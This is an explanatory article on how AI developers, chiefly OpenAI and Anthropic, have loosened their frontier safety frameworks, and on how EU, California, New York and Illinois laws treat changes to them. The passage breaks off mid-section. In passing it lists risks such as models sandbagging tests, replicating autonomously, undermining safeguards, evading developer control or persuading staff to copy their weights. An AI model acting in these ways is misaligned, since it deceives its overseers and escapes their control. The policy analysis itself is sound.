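# How AI developers weaken their published safety frameworks, and what publication laws do about it

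## What safety frameworks are and when they became a legal matter

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models describes the severe harms those models might cause, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or its developer might lose control of it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

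Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and they revise them often. Since August 2025, the European Union has required large developers to maintain a framework and account for changes to it, and California has done so since January 2026. Many revisions, both before and after those laws, have loosened promises in earlier versions. It is unclear whether having to publish and explain changes makes companies less willing to weaken their promises or only leaves a clearer record when they do.

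### One commitment, taken apart

The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. The cyberattack section of OpenAI's first framework, a "beta" from December 2023, is a good example because the framework's rules are short.

OpenAI (2023) tracked four risks: people using a model to break into or disrupt computer systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously.

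OpenAI promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever a model's "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. OpenAI would test the ordinary model and, to see the worst case, versions it had deliberately tuned for misuse with no protections switched on.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework's rules take effect. OpenAI graded each risk Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model reached High in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or could run such an operation from start to finish when given a detailed strategy. It reached Critical if it could produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws across all software, or carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

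If a model scored High or Critical before any protections were added, OpenAI had to secure it well enough to prevent leaks or theft. OpenAI also had to add mitigations (anything that makes the model less useful to an attacker) and rerun the same tests on the protected model.

OpenAI could deploy a model only if that second score, measured with protections on, was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if the score was High or below. A model that scored Critical without protections could therefore still be developed or deployed if its protections lowered the second score enough.

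In a later version, the developer might drop a risk from the list, test less often, raise the threshold for High, describe the safeguard more vaguely, or write that it "may consider" holding a model back where it once wrote that it would. A change is a weakening if it narrows a commitment's scope, reduces its force, makes it harder to trigger, reduces what the developer discloses under it, or lessens its consequences. A statement counts as a commitment whether it says the developer will, intends to or may do something, and changing "will" to "may" is one of the clearest weakenings.

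On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and that this called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI described the ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across *many* well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the beta version of its framework, it had written *all* software projects. The newer threshold is lower on that point, so the rule applies sooner, an example of a revision that strengthens a framework.

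Anthropic's policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), so a model that crosses a threshold must meet a higher standard, such as ASL-3, for both security and deployment controls. Other developers attach protections to thresholds in different ways, but most also require more protections once a model crosses one.

These conditional commitments vary in how firm they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding and the scoring is partly a matter of judgement, as the paper acknowledges. But a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field is unlikely to fully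 explain the low scores. The paper also found that most developers keep discretion over the big decisions, for example by qualifying a pause in development with phrases like "as appropriate". Such wording is hard to violate and leaves less to weaken, which matters when comparing a developer that started with strict promises to one that never made any.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first of these documents on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its beta on 18 December. Google DeepMind's first version appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before governments and companies met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety.

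At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments had no legal force, but the deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. Naver and Magic did so in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA each released their first framework, or a draft of one, between 3 and 17 February 2025. Together with three companies that already had frameworks, that made twelve, and writers on the subject often call all twelve frameworks "post-Seoul".

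Legal duties followed, first in the EU and then in California. The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of the riskiest models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give their framework, and each update, to the Commission's AI Office. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a framework and to give reasons when they materially modify it. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is unclear what would count as a violation.

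Any claim about what these laws have achieved depends a good deal on the order of events. Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), for which a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that he could retrieve. The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same dates for that company's policy up to version 3.3. Legal dates are in italics.

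| Date | Revision or legal date | EU obligations | California's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | before | before |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | before | before |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | before | before |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | before | before |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | before | before |
| *August 2025* | *EU obligations begin to apply* | | |
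| 20 August 2025 | xAI, first version after its drafts | after | before |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | after | before |
| *September 2025* | *California's governor signs SB 53* | | |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, retitled framework | after | before |
| *1 January 2026* | *California's duty takes effect* | | |
| February 2026 | Microsoft, second version | after | after |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | after | after |
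| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | after | after |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | after | after |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | after | after |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | after | after |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | after | after |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, third version after its drafts | after | after |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver, version 2.0 | after | after |
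| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | after | after |
| *August 2026* | *EU enforcement begins* | | |

"After" refers only to the date. California's duty applies to large frontier developers and the EU Code's to its signatories, so a revision can come after a legal date even if the rule doesn't apply to the company that made it. Five of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) are missing because they have issued only one labelled version.

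OpenAI's version 2 and DeepMind's version 3.0 were both substantial rewrites, but both came before California's duty took effect, so they are not evidence of what that duty does. DeepMind's version 3.0 came about seven weeks after the EU's obligations began, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Every revision in the table came before EU enforcement began, so there is no evidence yet of how developers revise their frameworks when the Commission can penalise them.

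The boundary on 1 January 2026 is also less sharp than the table suggests, because companies could respond to the law before it took effect. Anthropic issued a separate compliance document on 19 December 2025, and xAI's version of 30 December adopted the statute's phrase "Frontier Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Five of the ten revisions after the boundary are Anthropic's, so a simple count of versions reflects that company's frequent updates at least as much as any effect of the law.

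OpenAI does not appear in the later rows because it has not replaced its April 2025 version, the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which tracks three categories of risk where the beta had four. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with the California law and the EU Code, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. In August, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* for the technology site The Next Web.

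No new version of that text, or of any other developer's main framework, appears to have come out between the start of September 2026 and October. OpenAI was still measuring Astra against the existing Preparedness Framework on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. Anthropic removed a completed goal on testing its own safeguards from its Roadmap on 19 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but the Roadmap is a companion to the policy, so this is not a new version of the policy. If OpenAI publishes its rewrite, it will probably be the first large revision after all the dates in the table.

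### A weaker text and a weaker practice

A safety framework is a set of written promises. A company can do better or worse than it promised, and Anthropic has done both.

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its safety framework in October 2024, it admitted that it had not fully kept to version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The change weakens the written commitment, since the company now has to test half as often, but the tests themselves may have improved. An outsider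 cannot tell whether they have from the two texts alone, and the company's explanation, though plausible, comes from the party that gained the extra time.

In February 2026, Anthropic did more than its safety policy required. The policy then in force called for a written case about the risks of models pursuing their own goals only once a model crossed a particular threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had become difficult to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold and the company had separately promised such reports a few months earlier.

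Some changes only fix bad drafting, which a company could not do if it were barred from editing its framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this might mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

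A revision can also improve a framework and loosen it at the same time. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic AI Lab Watch called the new text clearly better than the old, with a more sensible structure and much more attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but too underspecified to be much of a commitment.

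So calling a change a weakening describes the wording and does not imply that the company became less careful, or meant to. Zhu, who compared the versions commitment by commitment, likewise draws no conclusion about motive. The wording still matters because it is usually all that people outside the company can check. An auditor who starts from the current version accepts every earlier loosening as part of the baseline, and California's penalties apply to breaches of the current framework, whatever the developer promised the year before.

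## What the laws require when a framework changes

A developer can weaken its framework by editing one sentence, and outsiders will notice only if they compare the two versions or the developer tells them. California requires developers to explain important changes to the public. The European Union requires them to explain every change to a regulator, but the public may see little of that explanation.

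### California: a reason, within 30 days

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each new model and may not mislead people about its catastrophic risks.

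A large developer must write a framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of models that it uses only internally. It must also describe how the company updates the framework, which is one of the ten topics.

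The legislature specified which topics a framework must cover but let companies decide what to say about them. A developer has to describe how it defines thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. A framework that left every release decision to the judgement of executives would arguably still count as describing an approach. The legislature probably allowed this deliberately, since it wrote that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

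The definition of catastrophic risk limits the law further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A developer that dropped a promise about some other danger, such as political persuasion, could argue that the promise was never part of its statutory framework, so the law did not require it to justify the change.

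A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must post the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The legislature did not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own change counts. A California court could borrow the test from US securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. But the court would have to decide whose view should replace the investor's, and a safety researcher and a business customer might disagree about what is important. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the statute's definitions each year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

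The laws set no rules for what a justification must contain. The developer does not have to list its changes, quote the old wording or keep the old version online. A paragraph with one general reason might be enough for a revision that made twenty changes.

A developer can also redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply to every document it publishes under the same section of the law, so it could redact parts of the justification too.

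SB 53's ban on false statements is the part of the law most likely to affect how a company describes a weakening of its framework. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A justification that presented a looser rule as a stricter one might well break this ban. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Since a justification is mostly opinion about which safety measures work, a developer could often rely on that exemption.

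Under California's law, only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. The Attorney General can seek it when a developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a safety incident, or breaks its own framework, but the law does not list weakening the framework as a violation.

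A change that the developer never published would be hard for the Attorney General to discover, but SB 53's whistleblower protections may help. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General what they reasonably believe is a violation.

### The EU: a changelog for the regulator

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning severe, large-scale harms. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules for frameworks are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Wikipedia's article on the Code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft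 and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter, which covers frameworks.

The Code requires more than SB 53 does about what a framework contains. A signatory must set out and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, sort risks into tiers, and describe the protections it would need at each tier. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also say who is responsible for managing risk and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model. A signatory therefore could not delete its acceptance criteria, but it could loosen them if it justified the new ones.

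For every update, however small, the signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. But the Code does not require a redline (a marked-up copy showing every difference), so a signatory could describe "how" in a short summary that omits the less flattering edits. The Commission's AI Office could catch this by comparing versions, since signatories must give it access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming a framework or an update.

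Signatories must also assess their frameworks every 12 months, counting from the release of a model, or sooner if they have reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A serious incident could be such a reason. They must judge whether the framework suits the risks of their models now and over the next 12 months, and record any instance since the last assessment in which they did not follow it, with the reasons. This makes it harder for a company to break a rule and then quietly rewrite it, because the next assessment must still include the breach. California requires an annual review but does not prescribe its content.

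Signatories to the Code have to publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive material. A company whose models all count as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code doesn't have to publish even the summary. The passage on publication doesn't mention the changelog. In practice, California law already requires a company covered by both regimes to publish its full framework, apart from redactions.

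The Code comes close to setting a minimum standard by requiring signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". A revision that left a company clearly behind its competitors would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the standard may change with industry practice. If several leading developers loosened the same promise within a few months, it would be harder to argue that any one of them had fallen behind.

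The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 for new models and apply to existing models from August 2027, according to the schedule in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

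These fines are for breaking the Act or refusing the Commission's requests. The Code is voluntary and, according to its preamble, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A missing changelog would therefore probably count against a company in a wider case about its risk management rather than carry its own fine.

### One weakened promise under both regimes

A hypothetical developer is covered by both sets of rules, and its framework includes the sentence "We will not release a model that crosses our biological weapons threshold until the required safeguards are in place." On Monday 1 March 2027, the developer replaces "will not release" with "may delay release of".

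In California, the developer first has to decide whether the edit is material. It seems clearly material, since the old sentence ruled out a release and the new one rules out nothing. But the company could call the edit a clarification and publish no justification, and the Attorney General would have to notice and disagree. If the company accepts that the edit is material, it has until 31 March to post the new framework and its justification, and it does not have to send either to a state agency. In the justification, it could describe "a more flexible release process" without mentioning the sentence that changed.

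The Code's requirements are the same whether or not the edit is material. The developer must write a changelog entry explaining how and why it changed the text, and must give the AI Office access to the new version by Monday 8 March, assuming it confirmed that version on the day of the edit. An official with both versions would find the change in minutes, but a European member of the public would probably find it only on the page that California law requires.

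California does not penalize a company for weakening its framework, but the company risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it misses the deadline or publishes a misleading justification. The edit also lowers its legal risk. Releasing the model without safeguards would have violated the old framework, and the Attorney General could have sued, but the same release would not violate the new one. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks makes firm promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a motive to replace them with vague ones.

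The statute also does not settle which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30-day window. Suppose the developer releases the model on 10 March and posts the revised framework on 31 March. On the day of the release, the public framework still contained the promise not to release such a model. The Attorney General could argue that the published version was binding, because a single sentence of the law requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it. The developer could reply that the legislature allowed 30 days so that developers could publish a change after making it. Either way, the developer would have to publish a report on the model no later than the release, including a summary of the steps it took to fulfil its framework, and a misleading summary could break the ban on false statements.

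The EU has no fine for the edit itself either, but signatories must still assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market and decide whether these are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add protections and assess the model again. Writing "may delay" into a framework does not remove that duty. The Commission could also fine the company if it concluded that the weaker framework was no longer state of the art, or that the company had failed to reduce systemic risks as the Act requires. But it would have to show that the company's risk management fell short, which is much harder than showing that it broke a promise. The company could also loosen its criteria for what counts as acceptable, as long as it gave reasons.

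### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the protocol had to specify protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework", the term California uses.

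The revision clause in New York's amended law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), is nearly word for word the same as California's. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", which the law again leaves undefined. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the hypothetical developer above would have to publish the same material under New York law by the same date.

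New York's law is stricter in a few ways. Developers have to describe their practices "in detail", and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules that require developers to publish more, or to send it their frameworks. The office could probably use this power to demand a list of changes without a new law.

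The office's power to dictate what a framework must achieve is much less clear. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had also introduced the amendment, proposed another bill with the same title, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). It would order the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". He would have little need for this bill if the amended law already contained such standards.

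Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois described it as modelled on the California and New York bills, and it has the same revision clause and penalties as New York's. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028, so the duty to explain changes to it in effect starts then too.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, whose duties include following the framework and justifying changes to it. To check that the developer justified changes as required, an auditor would presumably have to decide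 which changes were material, which no outsider has to do under the California or New York laws. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

But the audit covers compliance, not the quality of the framework. If a company removed half its promises, published the new version on time and gave a reason, an auditor could correctly report that it had complied.

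### Could federal law displace these duties?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that does so. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Such an order does not repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may make a state reconsider. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI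 and the Justice Department challenging the original.

The first of two main proposals in Congress, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft from June 2026. Its requirements for frontier models closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption of state law.

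The second proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes its section 9(b), which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits, or incident reporting. The duties to publish a framework and justify changes look like risk transparency, and Illinois's audits are clearly outside audits. The word "new" might protect state laws already enacted, but a developer could contest that.

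On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Whether California's justification duty survived would depend on how strict the federal version was, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The bill will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought the form of federal action on AI was still unclear.

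Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's, provided that the federal rules include substantially equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer counts as complying with the whole Illinois law to the extent that it follows a designated rule. The conditions for designation do not specifically mention justifying changes to a framework, so a federal rule without that duty might qualify. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting.

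### What each law leaves out

None of these laws requires a weaker framework to be reviewed before it takes effect. The EU Code comes closest, because a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The signatory has five business days to deliver the framework, which would leave the AI Office about a week to read it before the launch. But the Code sets the two-week deadline for adopting a framework and does not clearly extend it to updates, and it gives the AI Office no way to block an update before it takes effect. A waiting period would also delay corrections, such as Anthropic's fix to its ambiguous threshold in version 3.1.

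| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Changes the developer must explain | "Material" ones | All | "Material" ones | "Material" ones |
| Defines a material change | No | Not needed | No | No |
| Requires a list of changes | No | Changelog of how and why, but no redline | No, but the state office could probably add one | No |
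| Minimum content | Ten topics, no standards | Required elements, kept "at least state-of-the-art" | Ten topics "in detail", no standards | Ten topics, no standards |
| Forbids weakening | No | Only if the framework falls below the state of the art | No | No |
| Review before a change takes effect | No | No | No | No, but a yearly audit afterwards |
| Who receives the explanation | The public | The AI Office | The public | The public |
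| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

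## Narrowing which risks and models are covered

A safety framework applies only to the risks and models it specifies. A developer that promises not to release any model posing a high risk in one of its tracked categories can make that promise much weaker, without rewording it, by removing a category or requiring tests for fewer models. By late March 2025, Meta had narrowed its framework by cutting a few words from its description of the models covered, without changing the version number. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI narrowed both the risks and the models covered when it replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2.

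### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded persuasion on the same four levels as cyberattacks. A model scored Low if its writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and Medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source. It scored High if it was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

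OpenAI's rule against releasing a model that still scored above Medium with protections on therefore applied to persuasion too. The beta gave the example of a newly trained model that scored High on persuasion. OpenAI would not release it until protections brought the score down to Medium, and would secure it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups.

In version 2 of its safety framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria, which are based partly on Meta's framework. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm is immediate or has no feasible remedy.

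OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It did refer to its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Swinging an election might do enormous harm without killing anyone or causing a calculable financial loss. But the beta had described Critical persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy, so OpenAI had once considered it severe enough.

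OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling where content came from. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* quotes OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal as saying that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for *Fortune*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, since persuasion might be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion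 is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. The article also cites a finding that supports his point about ambiguity: researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that a framework for catastrophes can leave out harms that people can fix afterwards. He doubted that this applies to persuasion, because people persuaded by a model might not want to undo the result. A model at the Critical level could presumably convince people that it was below that level.

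The timing also looks bad for OpenAI. According to Axios, its recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion, so the next level, High, would have blocked a release unless protections lowered the score. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks just as their models approached them. However, changing public opinion across a country is much harder than writing a decent op-ed, so the models may not have been close to High.

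When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, it also dropped some other tests. The beta had grouped deception and social engineering with persuasion, and its sample scorecard included a test of whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Version 2 covers deception and social engineering only as parts of other risks that OpenAI is still researching.

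### From tracked to research categories

Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has a new list of "research categories" for dangers that OpenAI wants to study but that do not meet its criteria:

- nuclear and radiological weapons
- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources
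- sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests
- undermining safeguards

For research categories, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests, and share summaries with the public "where feasible". It sets no capability thresholds for them, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

The change matters most for replication. The beta rated a model Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, and OpenAI could not develop such a model further until protections had lowered the risk. In version 2, the "potential response" to the same ability is to make replication a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to write the thresholds and safeguards after it had found the problem.

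OpenAI said it did not yet understand these threats well enough to give them the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. thezvi disagreed, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating on their own. He also argued that a risk exists even if nobody can measure it yet, and that OpenAI should make a cautious judgement in the meantime. This is a general problem with the "measurable" criterion, since the dangers that researchers understand least are the most likely to fail it.

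He was content with the nuclear change because he considered biological weapons by far the biggest of the four weapons threats. OpenAI's reasons for it are also fairly strong. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and fissile material, and the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

Version 2 also extends the beta in two ways. It lists sandbagging, which the beta did not mention, and if a model reaches High in a tracked category, it calls for a report on how OpenAI would contain the model if it acted against OpenAI's wishes. But version 2 drops the beta's "unknown unknowns" process, which committed OpenAI to keep looking for dangers that nobody had yet named. OpenAI now reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

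OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they played no operational part in its work. Medium did play a part, as the highest score at which the beta allowed a release. But version 2 uses "below High" for the same purpose, so dropping the label need not change any decision. The public does lose some warning, because readers of the old scorecard could see a model move from Low to Medium and know that High was next. OpenAI still promises to publish its test results for major releases, but readers now have to work out for themselves how far a model is from High.

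### Which models need testing

In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI wrote that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one it has already judged to be below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The exemption does not apply if there is reason to believe that the new model is significantly more capable. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen data, and quantising means storing its weights with less precision so that it costs less to run.

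Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn reported that he was happy overall to see the framework updated but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

His criticism needs some qualification. The beta used fine-tuning for misuse to find out the worst a model could do. Version 2 keeps part of this. OpenAI still tests a variant that almost never refuses, and the framework suggests fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. The footnote concerns derived models that OpenAI might release in their own right.

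The exemption seems sensible for a quantised model, because storing the same weights less precisely is unlikely to add abilities. Fine-tuning can add them, so a model that OpenAI trained further on virology, for example, might cross a threshold that the original had not reached. The exception for more capable models would apply only if OpenAI had reason to suspect this, and it might have no such reason without running the tests.

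OpenAI also changed when testing starts. The beta called for tests throughout training. Version 2 applies to deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Version 2 is broader in one respect, because it expressly includes significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

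Developers have a lot of room to decide which models their frameworks cover. In the same week as the update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen criticized OpenAI and other companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

OpenAI also weakened its commitments to outside review. In the beta, it said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, and that independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it will work with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants this and if such testing is available and feasible. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion, so OpenAI could meet these terms without any outside testing.

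### What OpenAI listed in its changelog

An appendix to version 2 lists twelve "key changes". thezvi warned his readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete, and a comparison of the two versions supports him.

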